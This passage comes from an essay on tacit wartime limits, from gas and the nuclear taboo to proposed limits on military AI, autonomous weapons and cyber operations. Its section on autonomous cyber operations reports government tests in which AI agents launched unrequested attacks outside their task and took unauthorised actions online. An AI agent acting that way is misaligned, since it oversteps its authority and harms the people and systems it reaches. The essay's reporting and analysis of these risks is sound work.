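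Legro compares this theory with three others. In Clausewitz's idea of friction, accidents are largely due to chance and are more likely when fighting is complex and intense, but this explains little about why one accident leads to escalation and another doesn't. The security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another feel less safe, predicts escalation where surprise gives an advantage or where a state might lose its weapons by waiting. Traditional organisation theory assumes that all armed forces want freedom of action and prefer to attack, so it predicts that they would have pushed to use gas as well. Legro thinks none of the three predicts the events of the war well.

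The main criticism is that culture may add little to an explanation based on power and interest. In *Culture Clash*, Desch reviews cultural theories of security in general and thinks they are useful mainly as a supplement to realism, which explains what states do by their power and need for security. Legro's cases are open to this objection. Germany had a small surface fleet and an enemy that depended on imports, so submarine warfare was attractive whatever its naval officers believed. After the fall of France, Britain had few ways to hit Germany except from the air. With gas, each side could hurt the other badly. A theory based on interests therefore predicts much the same three outcomes as one based on culture.

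Legro partly answers this in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, where he describes wartime decisions on the use of force as least likely cases for his theory, because most scholars would expect outside pressures to overwhelm culture there. If culture matters even in these cases, it probably matters elsewhere too. But this argument works only if the cases can separate the effects of culture from those of interest, and three limits in one war are a small test. Duffield, Farrell and colleagues, including Price, also replied to Desch, so the dispute extends well beyond Legro's work.

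Nuclear weapons raise a further problem for Legro's theory. In the 1950s the American air force built its bomber command and much of its identity around nuclear attack. His theory implies that this should have pushed the United States towards using the weapons, yet it did not use them.

### Taboo or deterrence

The limit on using nuclear weapons had its first serious test in the Korean War. Many of President Eisenhower's advisers believed atomic weapons could halt the Chinese forces, and his administration seriously considered using them to end the war. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a four-phase escalation plan whose last phase was general nuclear war. The Cuban missile crisis followed a year later. The United States then fought and lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. Since 2022, Russia has made nuclear threats over Ukraine but not carried them out.

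Tannenwald argues that moral and political revulsion, as well as fear of retaliation, explains this record. Her evidence is what officials told each other in private. During the Korean War, one American official accepted that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve the same military results, but warned that "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different". On her account, Eisenhower worried about how people at home and abroad would react.

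A leader who doesn't share a norm may still obey it because others hold it. Eisenhower could expect a special penalty for using atomic weapons only if many other people already regarded them as different from other weapons. His concern about that penalty could be read as an ordinary calculation about reputation, which is a fair objection to the word "taboo" but a weaker one to the idea of a norm.

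Price makes a similar case about gas. States condemned it before anyone had used it on a modern battlefield, and they associated it with poison, long seen as a treacherous weapon. After the First World War, its defenders argued that gas killed fewer people than high explosives, but this did little to improve its reputation. Legro notes that in the Second World War the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some considered using gas for the same purpose illegitimate. This difference is hard to explain by the amount of suffering each weapon caused.

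The rival explanation is that states held back because they feared retaliation or had little use for the weapons. Wind could blow gas back over the troops who released it, masks gave good protection, and contaminated ground slowed an advancing army. Nuclear weapons are a poor way to fight guerrillas. In a chapter of *The Culture of National Security*, Price and Tannenwald answer the point about retaliation by listing wars in which states did not use gas although they had no reason to fear retaliation in kind, including the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Vietnam War. They add that the United States did not use gas against Japan even where gas would have given it a clear military advantage.

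Some of these examples are not clear-cut. American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which the US government said the ban did not cover. Until May 1945, using gas against Japan might have led Germany to use it in Europe. Still, there are enough examples to show that fear of retaliation in kind can't fully explain the restraint.

Italy, Japan, Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s and the Syrian government in the 2010s all broke the limit on gas, using it against enemies who had little or none to use in return. Deterrence therefore seems to explain much about where the limit broke, and the norm helps explain why many other states with the same opportunity did not use gas. This means that the norm alone offers weaker protection to a country that cannot retaliate.

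The gas limit held through the Second World War, a total war in which Germany fought on until its defeat. No nuclear power has yet faced losing a war for its own survival, so nobody knows whether the nuclear limit would hold in that situation.

More accurate weapons may also test the norm against using nuclear weapons. The American B61-12 bomb can have a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons, roughly a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with accurate low-yield weapons. Such weapons weaken objections to the harm a nuclear attack would cause, but not the objection to using nuclear weapons at all.

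### What surveys find

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used a survey experiment to test whether Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable, in which case its military advantages should hardly affect their answers. Participants were randomly assigned to read different versions of a story about an attack on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory, which varied how well nuclear and conventional strikes would work, and then answered the same questions. Support for the nuclear strike rose sharply when it was more likely to destroy the target. Opponents seemed mainly to fear a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to long-term self-interest than to a taboo.

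*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) posed a harder choice, modelled on President Truman's in 1945. In its scenario, summarised in War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade and lose another 20,000 American lives, or strike an Iranian city to end the war.

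In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino report that 56 per cent of a representative sample preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to an invasion. In a separate group, 67 per cent preferred a conventional strike that would kill the same number. Since only the type of weapon differed, the gap of 11 percentage points is a rough measure of how much the word "nuclear" mattered. Aversion to nuclear weapons was too weak to produce a majority against the strike.

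The number of deaths also made little difference. In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that about 60 per cent approved of the nuclear strike when it killed 100,000 civilians, and almost as many approved when it killed two million. These figures are not directly comparable with the 56 per cent, because approving of an attack is easier than choosing it over an alternative.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery later reran the Iran experiment with added questions and framings about ethics and the laws of war, and found that norms against targeting civilians did significantly constrain opinion. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that the Russians they surveyed would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, which looks more like a taboo on the weapon itself.

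The largest recent replication, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), reports 14 online surveys from 2024 with 2,957 American adults in total. The surveys kept the Iran scenario but varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued. When the story did not mention troop deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When 40,000 American lives were at stake, 50 per cent did. For a strike that would kill two million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. More than one in five chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

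Overall, respondents chose to continue the ground war about 70 per cent of the time, so this sample was more cautious than the one from 2015. But the samples differ, because the later surveys recruited paid volunteers, with equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans, and did not aim to represent the whole country.

The same researchers then added a third option. People who had first chosen between the ground war and a strike killing two million could now also choose a strike killing 100,000. Total support for a nuclear attack rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, and 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. Among people who had seen the smaller strike first, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. People who reject a forbidden act can therefore accept a smaller version of it, which is a further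 reason to expect all-or-none limits to hold better.

### From the public to leaders

These surveys can show how much freedom a leader would have at home. If half the public would back a nuclear strike to save troops, fear of voters is unlikely to stop a president who wants one. American officials were considering public reaction as early as 1950, when the policy paper NSC 68 predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt it was just (Schwartz 2024).

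His own experiments in the United States and India, which he describes in Lawfare, cast doubt on the second half of that prediction. Between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and support was no lower than for use by their own government. However, none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran in Sagan and Valentino's. Leaving out nuclear retaliation is a sensible way to isolate the norm, but it also removes what a leader facing a nuclear rival would probably worry about most.

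Surveys are less informative about what leaders themselves would choose. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 162 experimental results from members of the public and elites. In over 98 per cent of them, a change in the scenario moved both groups in the same direction, and in almost 90 per cent the size of the effect did not differ. This suggests that leaders respond to changes much as the public does, but they could still start from a much lower level of support. Other studies have found fairly large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear questions. Elite samples are also hard to get, and the one in *Out of the Loop Again* was 117 British members of parliament, few of whom would ever be close to such a decision.

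The setting of a study also matters. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictional scenarios lack real political stakes and context. Survey respondents have no generals or allies to consult and will not have to live with the result. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, found that giving people the option of specialised nuclear weapons, such as low-yield ones, made escalation more likely in a survey but had a weaker effect in a wargame.

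A mistaken idea of what the public wants can also restrain a leader. Eisenhower's worry about a public backlash could hold him back even if none would have come. Publishing surveys like these could weaken the limit a little if leaders conclude that voters would forgive them for breaking it.

### What the lasting limits had in common

Only two of the four limits lasted, and gas and nuclear weapons resemble each other in so many ways that history can't show which similarities mattered most. Six of them set these limits apart from those on bombing and submarines, at least in degree, and give a test for any proposed limit on military AI:

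- Each side could recognise a crossing for itself. Gas and nuclear explosions leave distinctive traces, whereas a bomb that hit a house might have been meant for the factory next door.
- The limit allowed no small or exceptional uses. Submarines could sink ships that resisted, and bombers could attack military targets inside cities.
- A crossing normally needed an order from the top. One submarine commander or one lost bomber crew could cross the other limits by mistake.
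- The armed forces had another way to go on fighting. Britain in 1940 had few means of attacking Germany except bombing.
- Leaders expected a crossing to cost them more than it gained, because of retaliation, lost support abroad or a precedent that others would follow.
- Many people already saw the weapon as different in kind, however much or little damage it did in a particular case.

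## Which military uses of AI could be set apart

Gas and nuclear weapons are things a soldier can point to. AI is a method that engineers can build into almost anything an army owns, and the most serious objection to a tacit limit on it starts from this difference. The objection runs as follows:

1. AI is an enabling technology that armed forces put inside ordinary weapons, much as they do with radios and engines.
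2. A tacit limit needs a visible break between the conduct it accepts and the conduct it rules out.
3. A missile guided by AI looks the same and does the same damage as one guided by older software. AI therefore offers no visible break, and rivals cannot form a tacit limit on it.

States could set some military uses of AI apart without limiting the whole technology. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, and they think a ban on all its military uses is out of reach. Earlier limits did not cover whole technologies either. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical before it was used as a weapon at Ypres, and the limit on gas did not extend to chemical factories. In 1982 HMS Conqueror, a nuclear-powered British submarine, sank an Argentine cruiser with conventional torpedoes, and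 nobody counted this as a nuclear attack. Without agreeing on what AI is, states could limit its use in a decision, such as whether to fire nuclear weapons, against a target, such as people, or for a function, such as choosing what to attack.

The second premise is mostly right. Self-interest alone cannot sustain a limit that nobody can monitor, as the repeated-game model showed. But a state might still learn of a breach, even months later, from a captured drone, a defector or a leaked order, and a government that expects to be found out has some reason to hold back.

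The third step of the objection is partly right but too sweeping. Defining a limit in terms of a decision makes it clear what the limit forbids, but doesn't help anyone see whether a person or a program made the decision. The objection therefore still raises a doubt about detection, which is a more serious problem for some limits than for others.

Scharre and Lamberth distinguish between whether states would want an arms control limit and whether it could work. States' interest in a limit depends on how useful and how horrible they think the weapon is. Whether the limit could work depends on how clear it is, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many states have to cooperate. Scharre and Lamberth mainly have written agreements in mind, but rivals who rely on an unwritten limit face the same questions, with fewer ways of checking compliance.

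### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. This limit does well on most of Scharre and Lamberth's criteria. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few have to cooperate. The rule is simple, and most leaders would gain little by giving up the decision to a machine. But that lack of incentive also makes the promise weak evidence of a norm, because a state that never wanted to automate the decision gives up nothing by promising not to.

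A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike is most tempted to automate nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. According to Western accounts, a small crew in a bunker would send out launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or that officers authorized in advance would.

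Other nuclear states have made promises that vary in breadth. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use, and made a similar commitment with Britain and France that year. India's delegate told the United Nations in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

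The General Assembly went further in December 2025 with a resolution demanding human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

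The nuclear states' objections to the resolution, which Mennesson and Harjani (2026) collect in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that these states were not rejecting human control, since none of the objections defends letting a machine decide. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text ignored how AI could improve nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks beyond command systems, and objected that it overlooked differences in how nuclear states run those systems and how much they disclose. India abstained on the broad text but endorsed the narrow principle of human control less than a year later.

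The resolution also urged nuclear states to publish policies on human control, and it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In December 2026, 75 states that support abolishing nuclear weapons called for those weapons to stay under full human control. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that the nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference where the 75 states made this call. The size of the majority against the nuclear-armed states matters less for a tacit limit than it would for a treaty. Only those states could break the limit, so what they do and say to one another matters more.

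A limit that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons still allows AI in most of nuclear command. Before a leader decides, sensors detect a possible attack, someone judges whether it is real, planners prepare options and advisers recommend one. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. If software had done his job and passed the warning up as genuine, it would not have broken the limit, because Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to fire.

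Mennesson and Harjani describe several ways AI could mislead people who formally remain in charge. There is little real data on nuclear attacks, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in practice. An enemy could tamper with the training data, and the fault might stay hidden until a crisis. The AI's advice may also seem more objective than a colleague's, which makes it harder for an officer under pressure to reject.

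A broader limit that kept AI out of nuclear command altogether would be hard to establish. Automation has been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Official policy on what AI does in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States was unclear, so SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, had to compare them using technical journals, media and industry reports. If specialists have to piece together where each state keeps a person in charge, a rival's warning officers can hardly count on human control during an alert.

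### Major military action without a person

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the second meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He used the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI". *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article by Frudd (2026), contains his fullest remarks. NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'* reports Xi's remarks in September. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the state news agency Xinhua's account of the November meeting.

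| Meeting | Speaker | Key words | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Xi | the development of AI should be "always under human control" | NDTV Profit |
| November | Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Frudd |
| November | Bessent | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Frudd |
| November | Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Frudd |
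| November | Xi | the two countries should ensure "that AI always remains under human control" | Global Times |

Bessent's three versions differ. The first covers "any" military decision, which would include routing fuel trucks, but it requires only that a person be "involved". It also implies that software will make some decisions. The second rules out autonomy, but only for "major" actions. The third applies to launching an operation, so a general could satisfy it by ordering a campaign and then leave every strike to software.

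The Chinese account of what Xi said about AI does not include the words "military", "major" or "autonomous". "Under human control" sounds stronger than "involved", but Xi applied it to AI in general, and in September to the development of AI, so a government could claim to honour it by supervising its technology companies. Xinhua also reports it as something Xi said the countries should do, while Bessent describes it as something the two leaders agreed. "Human control" could describe both governments' positions, but that doesn't show that either has accepted a particular restraint on its armed forces.

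VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained Bessent's agreement. The September summit did produce written accounts from both governments, which announced a channel for AI incidents, according to the summary in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government has explained how the November understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

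The most important word is "major", which could refer to the size of the force, the harm done or the rank of the person who would normally give the order. In the strait, A's software shuts down B's fuel network without firing a shot. The action is minor by size, but major by harm if B's troops can't move for a week, and major by rank, whatever the harm, if a minister normally approves such operations. A and B could therefore honestly disagree about whether A had kept to the limit. Schelling's argument against "some gas" applies because "major" marks only a difference in degree.

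Governments may have reasons to leave the word vague, since this lets two leaders announce something neither would sign in detail, and officials can define it later. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He would start by working out concrete scenarios in which AI errors could begin or worsen a conflict.

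Bessent's statement may still have some effect. If China does not dispute the American version, each government can expect the other to remember it, as Schelling's parachutists both remembered the remark about the highest hill. But the statement is less specific than that remark, which named one hill, because Bessent gave three descriptions that cover different conduct.

### Weapons that select and attack their own targets

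States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980s framework treaty with 128 parties. Since 2024 a Dutch-led group of government experts has drafted elements of a possible instrument. By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded these elements as a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

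On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the previous year's result as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the five opponents in 2026 as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told the newspaper that China keeps its position deliberately ambiguous by supporting a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

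The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended early on Saturday 21 November after all-night talks. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening treaty negotiations and finishing them within a year. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text. The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

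Accounts differ on which states resisted binding rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, says around 100 states favoured the move towards rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, which cites The Guardian, blames Russia above all for obstruction and adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany to the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet the same article lists European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Some governments may have preferred to avoid a treaty but been willing to accept one. France, for example, was one of 50 countries that in October called human control over the use of force urgent, a position compatible with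 not wanting a treaty.

The conference works by consensus, so one state can stop a treaty that nearly everyone wants. A tacit norm doesn't need a vote, but it needs restraint from the states most likely to fight each other. The 163 votes show that most governments see these weapons as a distinct problem, but they are little evidence of what Russia or the United States would expect the other to do in a war. Scharre and Lamberth's criterion about numbers also counts against this limit, since autonomous drones are fairly cheap and many states could build them.

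The Red Cross has proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon: unpredictable ones, whose effects the user cannot adequately foresee or control, and ones designed or used to attack people directly. Predictability is a matter of degree, and an outsider would need to know the software to judge it. The second ban limits targets, and its boundary is simpler. Outsiders can often see whom an attack hit, though not always what the weapon was aimed at.

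### What practice does to the limit

Bode argues that states settle the meaning of human control by what they build and use. Her argument applies to this whole class of weapons, and often nobody intends the result. An armed force buys a system that leaves its operator less time or less information. Soldiers train on it, commanders use it without a scandal, and other states buy something similar. The operator's remaining role then comes to count as enough human control. On her account, this tends to lower the standard, so states can keep promising human control while requiring less of it.

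Events in 2026 give this argument some support. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that by late September American and Russian delegates in Geneva had removed from a draft text a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. In November Bessent said that people should always be involved in military decisions. The two positions are consistent only if "involved" can mean less than checking the target. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran.

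In Ukraine, operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. But RBC-Ukraine reports that manufacturers who expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator still expect a person to decide on strikes. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but not on a wide scale (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Practice could therefore settle on a rule that a person approves the strike while software does nearly everything else. That rule would still limit the military use of AI, but less than most treaty supporters want.

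These facts don't prove that a norm has formed. A drone maker may leave the decision to a person because the software makes too many mistakes, in which case the habit will end when the software improves. Reports on Gaza and Iran contain much more about the number of strikes than about what each officer knew or rejected. Bode's mechanism is plausible, but testing it would require evidence that armed forces have come to regard the lower standard as proper, not merely convenient.

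Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Legro's history suggests that a service built around a weapon will argue for using it, as the German submarine arm did. The new command may do the same, but the announcement shows only what the Pentagon plans. Senator Mark Kelly, by contrast, introduced two bills in June to protect human accountability, judgment and skills in the armed forces, though Congress had not passed either by November.

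### Advanced AI projects as a special target

A different kind of limit would apply to building AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than wait for it to succeed. They would fear that the rival would use the system to dominate them or would lose control of it. If every leading state knows this, none can expect to win by racing ahead. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

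They describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and covert sabotage, rises to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and ends with physical attacks. To stop this from turning into a wider war, they want states to make the ladder known in advance, put data centres far from cities, and distinguish projects that threaten others from acceptable uses of AI. The limit would therefore require states to refrain from bids for dominance and to leave each other's ordinary AI projects alone.

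In the idea's favour, large data centres are hard to hide, and few states could make such a bid, so few would have to cooperate. The main objection is that no event marks when a project becomes a bid for dominance. AI systems improve gradually, without anything as unmistakable as a nuclear test, and the same data centre can train a customer service program or something far more dangerous. Outsiders might not see an improvement in the algorithms at all. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting on suspicion could destroy a commercial project and start the conflict the rival wanted to avoid.

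Better spying would reduce this problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues also favour more transparency. But a rival would need to know what the system could soon do, which even its developers may find hard to predict. The threat of sabotage might make states more careful without giving them a limit that both sides can recognise.

The two leading governments don't seem to be moving towards this limit. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, by Frudd's account. Believing that first place decides everything would give leaders a strong reason to race and their rivals a strong reason to fear them.

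### Three hard cases

For decades, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at a missile without human approval once the crew switches it to automatic mode. A limit on all weapons that select and attack their own targets would forbid these guns. Navies would reject that limit because a crew that had to approve each shot might be killed before it could fire, so the limit would need an exception for defence. Similar exceptions undid the limits on submarines and bombing, and attackers can usually describe their actions as defence.

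The Red Cross's ban on targeting people avoids most of this trouble, but not all of it, because the gun is built to fire at missiles but can still hit people. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The software was not aiming at people, but the two crew members had to eject. States would have to decide whether the limit protects anyone a machine might hit or only those it was meant to hit. They could accept only the second reading, but it depends on intention, which a rival cannot see.

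The second case is an attack drone that loses its radio link and carries on alone. Suppose B's jamming cuts off one of A's drones just after its operator has marked a particular truck. If the software only steers the drone to that truck, a person chose the target, and the drone has done little more than an older homing missile would. If the truck has gone and the software finds another, the software chose the target. B sees a burning truck in either case, and even the wreckage might show only that the drone was able to choose a target, not whether it did.

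Here B, the victim, causes the autonomous operation that the limit forbids by jamming A's drones in its own defence. A could avoid this by programming its drones to crash or return when they lose contact. That would be a clear rule, but B could then defeat them all by jamming. Armies that expect heavy jamming will therefore want drones that keep operating without contact. A rule that permitted autonomy "only when the link fails" would permit it in the battles where states would use it most.

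In the third case, an officer approves a hundred targets an hour that software has proposed, which leaves 36 seconds for each. The officer is "involved", so the practice fits Bessent's wording, and a report could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike. Whether the officer controls anything depends on what he or she can find out in that time and how often he or she rejects a target. Most of these approvals would probably fail the Brookings glossary's standard of informed and conscious decisions. They might pass if other staff had already spent days checking the same targets.

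The figure of a hundred an hour is invented, but the pressure to approve targets quickly is real. Antena 3 reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, an average of over 40 an hour. Many officers would have shared that work, and planners may have chosen many of the targets in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each one. States could set a minimum time per target, but it is hard to justify allowing 60 seconds and not 50, and a commander who is losing would have a strong reason to shorten the minimum.

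A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack, after software has assessed the warning and ranked the options. The president would then be in much the same position as the officer. The rule that a person decides would still hold, but the person might contribute very little to the decision.

### Comparing the candidates

The table scores each limit on the six features that the limits on gas and nuclear weapons had in common. It separately lists the Red Cross's ban on targeting people, because that ban handles the hard cases better than a limit on all autonomous weapons. The scores are judgements, and some could change with the technology. A method of proving that a person had approved an action would improve most limits' scores in the first row.

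The nuclear decision is the strongest candidate, partly because an older limit on nuclear use already exists. People already see nuclear use as different in kind, so states don't have to persuade anyone that the decision is special. None of the other candidates has this advantage. States could agree most easily to a limit on "major" action, but it would also be the hardest limit to apply.

| Feature of lasting limits | Machine takes the decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military action without a person | Weapons that select and attack any target | Weapons that select and attack people | Bids for dominance through AI |
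|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side can recognise a crossing | Partly: a launch is visible, but not who decided | No | Seldom, unless someone captures the weapon and its records | Partly: the victims are visible, but not the machine's role | No: data centres are visible, but not the threshold |
| No small or exceptional uses | Yes, if pre-delegation to a machine counts as a crossing | No: "major" invites exceptions | No: ships' defensive guns need one | Mostly, though crewed vehicles are doubtful | No: progress comes by degrees |
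| A crossing needs an order from the top | Usually | On some readings of "major" | No: a local commander or a lost link is enough | No, for the same reason | Partly: a company might cross first |
| Armed forces have another way to fight | Yes | Yes, though it may be slower | Less so where jamming is heavy | More so, since machines could still attack equipment | Not if the leader in AI wins everything |
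| Leaders expect a crossing to cost more than it gains | Yes for most; less so for a state that fears losing its leaders | Unclear | No for several military powers | Unclear | Only if they expect sabotage to work |
| Many people see it as different in kind | Yes | Partly | Yes for many governments, but not for some main users | Yes for the Red Cross and many campaigners | Not yet |

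## Autonomous cyber operations as a separate category

None of the limits compared so far clearly covers what A's software did to B's fuel network. The operation killed nobody, did not involve nuclear weapons and was only arguably "major". A limit on autonomous cyber operations would cover it, but rivals would first have to see these operations as different from the hacking they already do to each other.

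Autonomy does change the scale and speed of a cyber operation. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, note that the most impressive cyberattacks usually take long preparation and a capable organisation, which they consider one reason cyber conflict has not led to war. Software that can plan for itself weakens this restraint, because a state with enough computing power can run many copies at once. It could also decide in minutes what to disable inside a network, which might take a human team weeks. If B's defences were automated too, the two systems could respond to each other several times before anyone in either government had read the first alert.

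Software can also spread in ways that nobody planned. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that an armed robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. A program that copies itself to other machines has no such limit, and defenders would have to find every copy. Unplanned spread does not require AI, though. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-copying programs that spread worldwide in 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage, even though neither could adapt to the systems it reached.

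Finally, B can infer less about A's intentions from the result of an autonomous operation. If A's hackers shut down a fuel network, B can usually infer that somebody in A wanted that to happen. But if A gave its software a broad goal, such as slowing B's mobilisation, the software may have chosen the fuel network on its own, and A's leaders may not have expected the attack any more than B's did.

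Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute give some idea of what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) could do in 2026. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older OpenAI model. In an evaluation with real internet access, agents took unauthorised actions online in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute stopped those runs and found no resulting harm. The developers' cyber safeguards were switched off in both tests, so the figures don't show how often the public versions would behave this way. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence in 2025 that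 any state had deployed a fully autonomous military agent of this kind.

### Agreed competition

States have hacked each other for decades with no treaty to say what is allowed. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, argue that they have nonetheless been bargaining over it tacitly. They adapt Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", in which enemies fight within limits that both observe, even if neither fully understands how the other sees them. The argument has five steps:

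1. Networks connect rivals all the time, whereas borders keep their armies apart except in war. A state therefore has to assume that its rivals are always at work in or around its systems.
2. Many small operations can add up to a real shift in power. A state can steal designs, interfere in elections or rob banks without doing anything that resembles an armed attack.
3. A state that can gain in this way has little reason to start a costly war for the same ends.
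4. Rivals have therefore come to behave as if they accept an upper bound. They compete continually but stay below operations whose effects would match those of an armed attack.
5. They have not yet settled what is acceptable below that bound. Each state learns by acting, watching the response and adjusting, and these exchanges can gradually produce shared limits.

Fischerkeller and Harknett use "agreed" to mean only that acts such as Chinese theft of intellectual property and North Korean bank robbery have stayed within bounds that both sides seem to recognise. The word does not imply approval, and they stress that the United States has not accepted these acts.

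Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, prefer tacit bargaining because they think explicit bargaining has done poorly in cyberspace. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would steal commercial secrets by hacking, but the paper cites later evidence that operatives based in China continued to do so. Fischerkeller and Harknett want the United States to contest its rivals' operations continuously, partly because this would show which conduct it will not tolerate.

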